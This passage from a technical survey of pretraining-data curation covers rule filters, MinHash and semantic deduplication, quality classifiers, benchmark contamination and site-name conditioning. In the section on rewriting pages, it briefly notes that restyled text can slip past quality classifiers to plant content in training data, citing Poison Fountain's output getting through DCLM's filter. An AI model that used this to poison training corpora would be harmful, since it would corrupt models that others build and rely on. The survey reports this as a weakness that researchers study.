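3.5% of the documents remained. The rules removed 4.9 billion, and the three deduplication stages removed about 160 billion. Finally, the researchers dropped pages with little informative content and sampled from the rest, favouring useful and unusual pages.

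Models with 3 billion parameters were trained on 200 billion tokens from CuraWeb and from each of four other corpora. Dolma 3 is the corpus used to train Olmo 3, and FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Training text | Average of ten benchmarks | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CuraWeb | 48.1 | 47.2 | 8.2 |
| DCLM | 46.3 | 39.2 | 3.7 |
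| Nemotron-CC | 45.7 | 36.3 | 2.6 |
| Dolma 3 | 45.3 | 40.6 | 3.8 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 44.3 | 28.0 | 3.6 |

CuraWeb's lead over DCLM was 1.95 points after a trillion tokens, about the same as after 200 billion. At 200 billion, about nine-tenths of the lead came from three tests: MMLU, a harder version of it, and GSM8K. DCLM's model did slightly better on HellaSwag. This pattern fits a corpus with more technical text, but the final sampling and the step before it raised the share of science documents from 19.5% to 33.6%, so the benchmark results cannot show how much the gentler rules helped.

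In a separate test, models trained on text filtered by both rules and quality scores did about as well as models trained on text filtered by rules alone, but the combined method kept about twice as much text. The extra text matters most to developers who would otherwise run out.

### Deleting lines instead of pages

Gowtham and colleagues kept Gopher's thresholds in FLUX but replaced C4's banned-word rule, which drops whole pages, with rules that delete single lines. These rules remove lines such as cookie notices, "follow us" prompts, counts of likes, and menu trails with two or more parts separated by a symbol such as ">". FLUX drops any document that loses more than 5% of its words this way.

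The researchers tried four versions of the pipeline on the same 10,000 files. They trained a 530-million-parameter model on 10.6 billion tokens from each and compared the results with those from FineWeb's filters and from DCLM's filters without its quality classifier.

| Filters | Tokens left after deduplication | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Site blocklist and language detection only | 42.4 billion | 41.8 |
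| Adding document rules and banned words | 23.4 billion | 44.2 |
| Adding the first line rules | 21.0 billion | 44.7 |
| Dropping banned words, adding six more line rules | 27.2 billion | 45.5 |
| FineWeb's filters | 24.5 billion | 44.3 |
| DCLM's filters | 24.8 billion | 44.4 |

The first two rows are good evidence that rules help in general. Document rules removed 45% of the tokens and raised the score by 2.5 points. Cleaning lines produced smaller gains, and the last step changed two things at once, so either could explain the improvement. Each score comes from a single training run. With a model of 1 billion parameters, FLUX's lead over FineWeb shrank from 1.1 points to 0.5.

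FLUX can still reject a short page after deleting lines from it. Suppose the extractor left the advert and the footer ("Accept cookies | Privacy | Contact") in the gardening club's text. FLUX would delete the footer, which is about a tenth of the words, and then reject the whole page because the deletion exceeds the 5% limit. Even without that limit, the page would fail the 50-word minimum.

### Separate rules for each subject

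The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how Reflection sorted web pages by subject before applying any rules. Three small classifiers checked each page for mathematics, then code, then other science and technology, and the page went into the first group whose threshold it passed. The remaining pages went into an English or a non-English group. Reflection then searched for rules that suited each group.

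To compare rules, its researchers had a language model rate a sample of thousands of documents per group from 0 to 4. They defined the efficiency of a filter F as

e(F) = (average rating of the text kept − average rating before filtering) ÷ share of tokens removed

If a rule removes 20% of a group's tokens and raises the group's average rating from 1.5 to 1.7, its efficiency is the rating gain divided by the fraction of tokens removed, or 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 1. Removing text at random has an expected efficiency of zero. The researchers used a program to test many rules with one or two conditions, then read examples of what the best ones would remove and chose one. They repeated the search on the remaining text until no rule removed enough bad text to justify the loss.

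| Group | Tokens before the rules | Removed by rules | Then removed by quality classifiers | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.55 trillion | 45% | not used | 0.30 trillion |
| Code | 1.17 trillion | 18% | 52% | 0.46 trillion |
| Other science and technology | 3.99 trillion | 15% | 32% | 2.29 trillion |
| Other English | 46.96 trillion | 68% | 55% | 6.69 trillion |

Reflection kept about 1.8 trillion technical tokens that the standard filters would have removed, or 13% of the unique text in Beam's training mix. This figure shows how much the two sets of filters differ, but not how valuable the pages they treat differently are. The efficiency scores also depend on which language model rated the sample.

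Reflection's approach is stricter than CuraWeb's bypass. Reflection's rules removed nearly half of the mathematics, which suggests that many pages full of symbols are of poor quality. CuraWeb passes all such pages to the quality model and relies on it to reject the poor ones. Both methods need domain labels first, and a page that the classifier misses goes through the general rules. Relaxing the rules for all pages needs no labels but lets in more junk from other subjects.

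### Identical and near-identical copies

The simplest way to find copies is to compute a hash of each text, a short code that is the same for identical texts and almost certainly different otherwise. A program can sort the codes and keep one document for each. Reflection reduced 245 billion pages to 97 billion in this way. But changing one character changes the code, so a page that displays today's date looks new each day.

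To find near-duplicates, developers need a measure of overlap. They usually break each document into every run of five consecutive words and divide the number of runs that two documents share by the number that appear in either:

s = runs in both documents ÷ runs in at least one of them

Suppose the gardening club copied a 104-word article from a seed merchant. The article has 100 runs of five words. Changing one word in the middle replaces five of them, so the two versions share 95 of the 105 runs found in either one, and s is 0.90. With three changes far apart, s falls to 0.74, and with six it falls to 0.54. On short pages, a few edits can make a copy hard to detect.

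A large corpus has too many pairs of documents to compare them all directly. The 23.3 billion documents that reached this stage in CuraWeb form about 270 billion billion pairs. MinHash makes comparisons faster by reducing each document to a short list of numbers. A hash function assigns each five-word run an effectively random number, and the program records the smallest one in the document. Two documents have the same smallest number only if the run that produced it appears in both. Every distinct run in the two documents is equally likely to produce the smallest number, so the chance of a match equals the overlap, which is the share of those runs that appear in both documents. The program repeats this with many hash functions and uses the share of matching numbers to estimate the overlap.

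A technique called locality-sensitive hashing then finds likely matches without comparing all the lists. FineWeb's developers used 112 hash functions and divided the results into 14 bands of 8. Documents count as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one band. The chance of this follows in three steps:

- All eight numbers in a given band agree with probability s^8.
- No band agrees with probability (1 − s^8)^14.
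- At least one band agrees with probability 1 − (1 − s^8)^14.

At a similarity of s = 0.75, the chance that two documents agree on all eight hashes in a band is s^8, or about 0.10. The chance that they agree on none of the 14 bands is 0.90^14, or about 0.23, so the program finds the match 77% of the time. RefinedWeb used 9,000 hash functions in 450 bands of 20, which gives a sharper cut-off.

| Overlap s | Chance of a match, FineWeb | Chance of a match, RefinedWeb |
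|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | almost 100% |

FineWeb's settings would have about a 73% chance of catching the club's copy with three changed words and about a 10% chance of catching the one with six. RefinedWeb's version makes fewer mistakes near the threshold but needs 80 times as many hash values. Penedo and colleagues judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the additional computation.

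FineWeb's program can also group pages that don't match each other. If pages A and B both match page C, it puts all three in one group and keeps a random one. Reflection reduces such errors by using MinHash only to suggest duplicates. A second program then counts the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one document into the other. If the texts are close enough, it removes the one from the lower-priority source or with the lower quality score. For very long documents and very large groups, Reflection sometimes skips this check to save time.

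Gowtham and colleagues use a Bloom filter instead of lists of hashes. The filter is a large table of bits that records which word sequences have already appeared. The program drops a paragraph if more than 80% of its sequences are in the table, and drops the whole document if enough of its paragraphs are repeats. This reduced two filtered snapshots from 602 billion tokens to about 398 billion. If the table is too small, most of its bits end up in use and the program starts to treat new text as repeated. With one undersized table, it kept 865 gigabytes of text instead of 944.

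Similar methods remove test questions from training text, but they need a different measure of overlap. A question copied into a long page makes up only a small part of the page, so s would be close to zero. Reflection removes a page if it contains at least 30% of a test item's 13-token sequences. Gowtham and colleagues, using a similar tool, found 243 contaminated documents among about 62 million. These contained text from 517 test items, 322 of them from MMLU.

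### Pages that say the same thing in different words

MinHash misses copies that have too few words in common. Li and colleagues found many pages built from shared templates, such as salary calculators for each American state, tax pages for different places and reference sheets for colour codes. Some groups had hundreds of thousands of pages, and 99.96% of the pages in the most repetitive group were duplicates. They also found later captures of pages that had changed slightly more than MinHash's threshold allows.

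Semantic deduplication looks for documents with similar meanings. A model turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts about similar things. The program groups the embeddings into clusters and compares those within each cluster by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and lower otherwise. Developers usually remove a document if its similarity to another exceeds a threshold, such as 0.95.

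Embedding-based deduplication is prone to wrongly matching technical pages because they share so much vocabulary. Two proofs about prime numbers can have similar embeddings but prove different things. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check matched pairs, they found that 37.5% of those with similarity scores from 0.99 to 1.00 were not duplicates. Similarity thresholds also don't carry over between embedding models. One model they tried tended to match documents with similar openings, and more than 40% of its high-similarity matches were wrong.

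The solution requires more evidence before removing a document. Each match adds points to the document's score based on how similar the match is, and the program removes the document only if its score is at least 10.

| Similarity | Points | False positives with one match | False positives with the points system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 1.00 | 8 | 37.5% | 28.0% |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | 7 | 34.8% | 21.9% |
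| 0.96 to 0.98 | 6 | 42.2% | 23.1% |
| 0.95 to 0.96 | 5 | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| 0.94 to 0.95 | 4 | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| 0.92 to 0.94 | 3 | 71.6% | 34.5% |
| 0.90 to 0.92 | 2 | 85.0% | 44.4% |

No single match is worth 10 points, so a document needs at least two matches. The researchers argue that errors should fall exponentially as confirmations increase. But if errors in the top band were independent, two matches would both be wrong only 0.375 × 0.375 = 14% of the time, and the measured rate is twice that. The errors are probably correlated, because a page that resembles one unrelated proof is likely to resemble others.

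This stage removed 1.55 billion documents from CuraWeb. If the error rates in the table apply to them, between 0.3 and 0.7 billion were not duplicates. Technical pages seem to have been affected most. Science pages fell from 25.1% to 19.5% of the documents, which means that the stage removed about 37% of science pages and 13% of other pages. Some of the removed science pages were probably calculators and conversion tables that the classifier had labelled as science, so not all of these removals were a loss. Skipping the stage lowered benchmark scores, which suggests that removing the templates was worth the mistaken removals.

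### Removing copies across snapshots or within each one

Common Crawl revisits pages, so a developer who pools snapshots must decide whether to keep one copy of a page in the whole corpus or one per snapshot. Penedo and colleagues expected removing duplicates across the whole corpus to work better. They tested both options on 96 snapshots, which held about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering, and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each version.

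| Method | Tokens left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MinHash across all snapshots | 4 trillion | little better than no deduplication |
| MinHash within each snapshot | 20 trillion | as good as RefinedWeb |
| The same, then one page per web address | 5.6 trillion | worse than within each snapshot |
| The same, then one copy of each line | 4.4 trillion | worse than within each snapshot |

To find out why, the researchers looked at a snapshot from late 2013. They had deduplicated the snapshots from newest to oldest, so the program had already removed about 90% of this one's text because it also appeared in later snapshots. They trained one model on the remaining 31 billion tokens and another on the removed text, after removing duplicates within it. The second model did better. The remaining text contained more adverts, keyword lists and badly formatted pages than the removed text.

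A likely reason is that good pages stay online longer. A useful reference page may appear in dozens of snapshots, while a spam page may vanish before the next crawl. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot keeps dozens of copies of the reference page, which amounts to upsampling it. In the earlier example, deduplicating across all twelve snapshots would lower the core sites' share from 46% towards 25%.

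Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing groups of hundreds of thousands of copies. They think removing groups of fewer than about 100 copies, roughly the number of snapshots, can do harm. Spam that appears in only one snapshot survives either method, and they suggest removing it with quality filters.

The test's small size limits what it can show about large training runs. The researchers simulated an extreme case with 100 identical snapshots of 200 billion tokens each. A sample of 350 billion tokens would contain each document fewer than two times on average, though some would appear up to eight times. Training on all 20 trillion tokens would repeat every document 100 times. The smaller run would reveal little of the harm from so much repetition, so the best choice for a model the size of Beam could be different.

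Reflection removes duplicates across its entire training mix, then repeats each page a number of times that depends on a quality score rather than on how often Common Crawl returned to it. Its best English web pages appear about twice, and the web text it keeps appears 1.5 times on average.

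## Quality classifiers

Rule-based filters cannot separate a clear explanation of photosynthesis from fluent celebrity gossip, because both pages have normal words, lines and punctuation. To separate them, developers use a quality classifier, a small model that scores each document, and keep the documents that score above a threshold. "Quality" means whatever the developers trained the classifier to recognise, and different teams have used different signals.

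### Resemblance, perplexity and ratings

For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and books from ordinary Common Crawl pages. It then sampled pages at random, with high-scoring pages more likely to be kept. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta and Google used similar classifiers for the first LLaMA models and PaLM, with Wikipedia as the main example of good text.

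CCNet, a pipeline that Facebook researchers released in 2020, filters pages by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. It uses a simple model trained on Wikipedia and keeps the pages with low perplexity, so it needs no examples of bad text. This removes garbled text, but it probably also penalises good writing that is unlike an encyclopedia, such as dialogue or forum answers.

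For the DCLM corpus, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, returned to judging pages by their resemblance to chosen examples, but used different examples. They trained fastText, which many developers use to identify languages, to distinguish ordinary web pages from a reference set. The set combined OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly machine-written instructions and answers, with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.

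Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 rate pages for educational value, then trained a small model to predict the ratings. FineWeb-Edu consists of the pages with high predicted ratings.

### From labelled pages to a threshold

To build the FineWeb-Edu classifier, researchers took 460,000 random pages from an early 2024 snapshot and had the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 score each one from 0 to 5. The model added points one criterion at a time, which worked better than giving a single overall rating. The researchers told it to focus on primary and middle school material because it otherwise tended to favour highly technical pages, such as research paper abstracts.

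Running a model of that size on all of FineWeb would cost too much, so the researchers trained a cheap substitute. An existing model turned each page into an embedding, x. The researchers left that model unchanged and fitted only a list of weights, w, and a constant, b:

score = w · x + b

They fitted w and b on 410,000 pages to bring the scores close to Llama 3's, and checked the result on the other 50,000. They then rounded each score to a whole number and kept pages with a 3 or more, so the cut-off before rounding is about 2.5. If the gardening club's page scores 2.3 because it gives sound advice but explains little, it is rounded to 2 and removed. A longer version that explained how blight spreads might score 2.6 and be kept.

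At this threshold, the classifier's F1 score was 82%. F1 combines precision P, the share of kept pages that deserved to be kept, with recall R, the share of deserving pages that were kept:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

If precision and recall were both 82%, Llama 3 would have rated nearly one in five pages in FineWeb-Edu below 3, and the filter would miss nearly one in five of the pages that Llama 3 had rated 3 or higher. The measure treats Llama 3's ratings as correct, so it does not measure how good those ratings were.

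Scoring FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and the threshold of 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9%. Penedo and colleagues then trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each corpus. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Penedo and colleagues chose the threshold of 3 because it gave the best balance between such knowledge tests and others like HellaSwag.

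### DCLM's controlled comparisons

Published corpora are hard to compare because their makers usually train different models in different ways. DCLM is a testbed designed to avoid this problem. Participants start from the same pool of 240 trillion tokens, taken from all of Common Crawl before 2023, use the same training recipe at one of five scales, and evaluate their models on the same 53 tests. Rankings of ten data recipes at the second-smallest scale agreed closely with rankings at the largest (a correlation of 0.92), so researchers can test ideas on small models using less compute.

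The table compares several filters using models with 1.4 billion parameters. The score is an average over 22 of the tests, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Filter | Average score |
|---|---|
| RefinedWeb's rules only | 27.5 |
| Best 20% by PageRank | 26.1 |
| Removing pages with similar meanings | 27.1 |
| Asking a language model whether the page is useful | 28.6 |
| Low perplexity | 29.0 |
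| fastText with DCLM's reference set | 30.2 |

Filtering pages by their links gave worse results than not filtering, which fits what Ostendorff found about crawling by centrality. The simplest classifier did best, but Li and colleagues did little to measure how much scores vary between runs, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. They also report that human judgements of quality were of limited use in finding good training text.

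In a second set of tests, with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens, they varied the reference set and the threshold.

| Reference set | Share of pages kept | Average score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and simple explanations | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Instructions and simple explanations | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| Instructions and simple explanations | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |
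| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Pages linked on Reddit | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked on Reddit, as for GPT-3 | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |

Doubling the share of pages kept lowered the average score by 2.3 points and the MMLU score by 5 points. The choice of reference set mattered at least as much, since the classifier based on GPT-3's sources had a lower average at its strictest setting than DCLM's classifier had at its loosest.

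These runs were short enough that no model ran out of text. In a longer run, a strict threshold forces the developer to repeat pages:

passes through the text = training tokens ÷ (share kept × unique tokens in the pool)

The final DCLM corpus has 3.8 trillion tokens, but only about 1 trillion remain after all near-duplicates are removed. If lower-scoring pages have the same rate of duplication, the pool the corpus was selected from holds about 10 trillion unique tokens. Training a model on 15 trillion tokens from this pool would take 15 passes through the text if the classifier kept the top 10% of pages, and 7.5 passes if it kept the top 20%. Earlier research suggests that repeating text brings diminishing returns after about four passes, and staying within four would require keeping at least 37.5% of the pages.

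Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from DCLM with some code and mathematics added. It scored 64% on MMLU, against 66% for Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much computing. Hand-picked sources helped less when the web text was well filtered. Replacing a third of the text with Wikipedia, books, papers, code and Stack Exchange raised the average score by 2.2 points when the rest came from C4, but lowered it by 1.6 points when the rest came from DCLM.

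### Combining classifiers

In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) tried to recover some of the 90% of text that such filters discard. They used DCLM's classifier and two of their own, which they trained on the same 460,000 pages as FineWeb-Edu's but with ratings from Mistral's and Nvidia's large models. They avoided the FineWeb-Edu classifier for licensing reasons, because it was trained on Llama 3's output.

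Each classifier ranked all the documents and divided them into 20 equal groups, numbered 0 to 19. A document's final score was the highest of its three group numbers. Group 19 would have held 5% of documents if the three rankings had been identical, and 14% (1 − 0.95³) if they had been unrelated. It holds 12.6% of Nemotron-CC's original tokens, which suggests that the classifiers mostly disagreed about the best pages. In a separate check on one snapshot, the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers together selected 11.4 million documents but agreed on only 10% of them.

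The researchers then tested whether the scores predicted which text improves a model. They took a model with 8 billion parameters that was 70% of the way through training and trained it on 50 billion more tokens, about a third of them from one of the 20 groups. They repeated this with other groups, then merged the 20 groups into five levels based on the benchmark results.

| Level | Final score | Original tokens | Rephrased tokens added |
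|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 553 billion | 1,537 billion |
| Medium-high | 18 | 504 billion | none |
| Medium | 12 to 17 | 2,023 billion | none |
| Medium-low | 7 to 11 | 894 billion | none |
| Low | 0 to 6 | 402 billion | 336 billion |

The original text comes to 4.4 trillion tokens and the rephrased text to 1.9 trillion.

The combination mainly increased the volume of good text. It labelled 25% of the tokens in 13 snapshots as high quality, compared with 11% for DCLM's classifier and 8% for FineWeb-Edu's. Models trained on the three selections scored 56.4, 56.0 and 55.4 on MMLU. On nine other tests, the combination's average was 1.0 point above DCLM's, but all of that lead came from Social IQA, on which the DCLM selection did unusually badly.

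Su and colleagues also stopped applying rule-based filters to pages that a classifier rated highly. The filters had been removing 18% of the tokens in those pages. Exempting these pages gave an MMLU score of 57.5, compared with 55.5 without any rule-based filters.

The main comparison used 8-billion-parameter models, each trained on a trillion tokens, with 73% of the tokens from the corpus under test and the rest from a fixed mix of code, papers, books and other sources.

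| Corpus | Unique original tokens | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality part | 0.6 trillion | 59.0 | 60.1 |
| Nemotron-CC, all | 4.4 trillion | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| DCLM | 1.0 trillion | 53.4 | 57.0 |
| FineWeb-Edu, threshold 3 | 0.2 trillion | 42.9 | 53.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu, threshold 2 | 1.1 trillion | 42.4 | 53.2 |

Training on all of Nemotron-CC works as well as training on DCLM, and Nemotron-CC has more than four times as much unique text, which developers need for long training runs. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from Nemotron-CC, scored 70.3 on MMLU, compared with 65.3 for Llama 3.1 8B.

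In the two FineWeb-Edu rows, lowering the threshold to 2 gives five times as much unique text and leaves the average unchanged. But HellaSwag rose from 70.7 to 75.4, while CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, fell from 30.0 to 25.5. The stricter version was also at a disadvantage because its model saw each unique token between three and four times, while the other model was trained without repeating any.

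### Rewriting pages that score badly

With a threshold alone, a developer can either drop a low-scoring page and lose its information or keep it and train on its faults. A third option is to rephrase the page. Su and colleagues used Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, to rewrite low-scoring pages in the style of Wikipedia. They gave it passages of up to 512 tokens because the model tended to oversimplify longer ones.

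Replacing the low-scoring pages with the rewritten versions raised the average benchmark score by about 1.5 points, with most of the gain on science and common-sense questions, but the MMLU score fell by 1.1 points. The researchers suspect that rewriting may have introduced some false statements, but they did not check the new text against the originals.

They rephrased the best pages for a different reason, to avoid repeating them. The rewriting model turned these pages into question-and-answer pairs, summaries and lists of facts. A model trained on the best pages four times, plus the rephrased versions, scored nearly a point higher than one trained on the same pages eight times. Part of the gain may come from practice with the question format, since some generated pairs were multiple-choice questions like those in the benchmarks.

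Other developers rewrite only the pages that score just below the cutoff. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes how the makers of ELMOD, a small German language model, used a FineWeb-Edu-style classifier to find pages scoring between 1.5 and 2, then rephrased them. These pages already contain some educational content, so they probably need less change than the lowest-scoring ones.

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a text in Wikipedia's style can raise its "educational" score enough to get it past the filter. A higher score after rewriting is therefore weak evidence that the content has improved. The researchers also warn that someone could exploit this to plant text in training data. This sensitivity to style would help explain why DCLM's classifier accepted so much of Poison Fountain's output, which copies the style of technical writing.

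### Whether the score measures quality or the benchmark

Developers choose reference sets and thresholds by their effect on benchmarks, so critics suspect that the classifiers' scores measure closeness to the benchmarks. Nait Saada and colleagues at Apple and Oxford tested this with models of 350 million parameters. They trained classifiers on several reference sets, kept smaller and smaller shares of a web corpus, and measured the models' accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, and their loss on the reference set.

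Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy. If the classifier had been finding text like the reference set, loss on the reference set would have fallen too. It fell at first, then rose, and with two of the reference sets the strictest filters gave a higher loss than no filter. The explanation lies in how such a classifier ranks pages. For a page x, let p(x) be how common such pages are in the reference set and q(x) how common they are in the web corpus. An ideal classifier gives the score

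s(x) = p(x) ÷ (p(x) + q(x))

which depends only on the ratio of p to q. Suppose that worked examples make up 2% of the reference set and 0.5% of the web corpus, while general articles make up 10% of both. Worked examples score 0.8 and general articles 0.5, although general articles are five times as common in the reference set. The filter selects pages that are unlike the bulk of the web, and much of the bulk is noise.

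Filtering a web corpus with a reference set can produce better training data than the reference set itself. A model trained directly on a reference set built by one round of filtering scored 50.1%. When that set was used to filter the web corpus again, a model trained on the best 1% scored 53.8%.

They then proposed a test of quality that does not use benchmarks. If one text is better than another, a model trained on the better text should predict even the worse text more accurately than a model trained on the worse text. This mostly held when they made text worse by scrambling its word order, but it did not hold for the classifier's quality levels. The best results on ARC-Easy came from using ARC-Easy itself as the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that this kind of filtering should be seen only as a way to align training text with the tests.

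The scores do contain some information about bad text. In ELMOD's comparison on German tasks, the model trained on pages the classifier had rejected did worst. DCLM's classifier also improved the average over all 53 tests. But these are still benchmarks, and many of them consist of short questions with short answers, the format of DCLM's reference set.

Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, used a broader definition of quality for a family of French and English models. Llama 3.1 labelled 500,000 pages as low, medium or high quality, based on accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness to a general reader. The small classifier trained on these labels reads only the first 512 tokens of a page. A language model tended to rate the Gaperon models' writing above that of comparable models, but the Gaperon models scored lower on benchmarks. The instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter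 version scored 53% on MMLU, compared with 60% for the similar OLMo 2.

This suggests, but does not show, that the classifier caused the low scores. In a pilot with 50 billion training tokens, training on the top tenth of pages ranked by the new classifier gave about the same results on five benchmarks as training on FineWeb-Edu, and the final models trained on text from both. Godey and colleagues list other possible causes, including choices in their training software.

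### Test questions that score highly

Many classifiers give high scores to pages that reproduce a benchmark question with its answer. To measure this, Godey and colleagues hid 35 test items, from MMLU, GSM8K and a set of graduate-level science questions, among 99,965 ordinary FineWeb pages. They ranked the whole collection with four classifiers. DCLM's put every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's also ranked them high, while Gaperon's did not noticeably favour them.

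A filter that keeps every page with test questions and a share k of all other pages multiplies the proportion of test-question pages by about 1/k. The factor is about 10 for DCLM's 10% threshold and 20 for a 5% threshold. Godey and colleagues found exact matches for 24% of MMLU's questions in OLMo 2's training text, which included DCLM, compared with 1% for OLMo 1. One educational website in DCLM had published a large part of MMLU's electrical engineering questions with answers. Some of the other matches were false positives, because a question such as "Which of the following statements is true?" appears in many places.

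It is less clear how much the leaked questions raise scores. OLMo 2 scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the rest, but EuroLLM, a European model with its own training mix, scored 6.4 points higher, and Llama 2 scored 3.9 points higher. The matched questions may be on the web in so many places that every model has seen them, or they may be easier.

Li and colleagues had checked for this by deleting the MMLU questions they could find in DCLM and training again. The score rose from 51.8 to 52.7, so leaks do not explain DCLM's lead, although chance could hide an effect of less than a point. Godey and colleagues deliberately continued training their models on mixes in which up to 75% of the text came from benchmark test sets, and the results were only moderately better than those of other open models.

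The risk seems to be growing, however. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that contamination inflates scores about 2.5 times as much in models with 8 billion parameters as in models with 1 billion, so small test runs may understate the inflation. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have only been pretrained, on 20 benchmarks. Given a few examples, some of the models wrote out other test items in full, including the answers. The researchers propose that developers also publish an adjusted score that counts every leaked item as wrong.

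Rephrasing seems to add little test-set contamination. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that, in the worst configuration tested, 5,991 of 10.5 million rewritten documents (0.057%) shared a run of ten tokens with a test item.

Developers also have little incentive to remove test questions. Su and colleagues left them in Nemotron-CC, noting that there was no agreed method for removing them and that nobody had removed them from the corpora they were comparing it with. Godey and colleagues also left them in Gaperon, because they expected readers to compare their models with others whose developers had not removed test questions.

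### One score or several

A well-written page full of errors can get the same quality score as an accurate but badly written one. *CORTEX* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) asked three large models, including GPT-5, to give each page of Chinese text a single score between 0 and 1, considering causal reasoning, explanation, factual accuracy and expression, and marking down adult, gambling and advertising content. The average of the three scores became the label for training a small classifier, so the label does not show which fault lowered a page's score.

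CORTEX uses one classifier to separate time-sensitive pages, such as news, from timeless ones, such as tutorials, and scores each group with its own quality classifier. Another classifier scores individual sentences, and the pipeline deletes the poor ones. From one autumn 2025 snapshot, the pipeline obtained 73 million Chinese documents, kept the best 21%, and removed about a tenth of the remaining tokens through this sentence filtering, which left 24 billion tokens.

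Gan and colleagues then continued training four existing models on CORTEX's timeless finance pages. All four improved on a Chinese finance test, with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rising from 39.4 to 50.8. Extra finance text of any reasonable quality might also have raised the scores. The main experiments did not include unfiltered finance pages or a single-criterion classifier, so they cannot show what the broader criteria added.

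*Edu-QuRating* (2026) rates pages from FineWeb-Edu separately for factual accuracy, engagement and teaching structure, and keeps only those above the median on all three. This would keep 12.5% of the pages if the scores were independent (0.5³) and 50% if they were identical. Nemotron-CC's rule instead requires a high score from only one classifier. With three independent scores and a cut at the median, that rule would keep 87.5%. Separate scores let a developer choose between these rules or set a stricter limit for accuracy than for style.

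### What the largest developers disclose

The leading laboratories have published little about how they filter text, and much of what they have published is old. OpenAI described GPT-3's classifier in 2020. Penedo and colleagues note that Meta for Llama 3 and Microsoft for Phi-3 used classifiers trained on a language model's ratings, as FineWeb-Edu later did, but that neither company released the filtered text. Penedo and colleagues call curation choices "closely guarded trade secrets". In 2024, Li and colleagues made the same complaint about Llama, Mistral, Gemma and other models with downloadable weights, whose documentation describes the training text only in outline or not at all.

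Reflection disclosed more about Beam than most developers do, including how much text its classifiers removed from each group of pages. For the closed models that now lead the field, outsiders don't know what signal the classifiers learn from or where the developers set the threshold.

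## Building domain labels after the fact

Filters remove documents from a corpus but do not sort the remaining ones by subject or kind of writing. Developers who want domain labels have to make their own, mostly from web addresses, clusters of similar documents, or a written list of categories that a classifier applies.

| Method | What it needs | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | the crawler's own records | almost nothing | millions of groups, most of them tiny |
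| Clustering | a way to turn each document into an embedding | one pass over the corpus | groups have no names and say little about the kind of writing |
| Written taxonomy and classifier | a list of categories and many labelled examples | labelling the examples, then one pass over the corpus | the classifier copies the errors in its examples |

### The web address

Every page in Common Crawl comes with its address, so a developer can group pages by site. But choosing how much text to take from each site means trying different mixtures, and nobody can do that for the 14.7 million small sites that Wettig and colleagues counted in their sample. Ignoring small sites would leave out a lot of text. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) report in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* that the most common 2% of site names in the DCLM corpus cover only 65% of the text.

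This team, based at Princeton, showed the site name to the model instead of using it to set proportions. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens from DCLM in two stages:

1. For the first 90% of training, each document began with a line giving its site, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The researchers calculated the loss only on the document's own tokens, so the model could use the site name but did not have to predict it.
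2. For the last 10%, the "cooldown", documents came without this line, so that the model would also work without one.

The model trained with site names averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7 for the same model trained on plain text. A plain-text model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so adding site names cut the training text needed by a third. The cooldown, a final phase of training without site names, was essential, because a model that saw them until the end scored only 50.3 when tested without them.

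The results varied between tests, from a gain of 5.2 points on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, to a loss of 1.6 points on Social IQA. Perplexity on held-out text did not improve. Each result comes from a single training run on English text, although the method also helped models of other sizes and models trained on C4 and RefinedWeb.

The researchers then varied what the model saw before each document.

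| Line before the document | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.7 |
| Ending of the site's name | org | 56.2 |
| Site's name | en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
| Full address | en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Bill_Gates | 56.8 |
| Random code for each site | 7dsjuj3a-olp0 | 56.7 |
| Topic written by a language model | technology leader biography | 56.6 |

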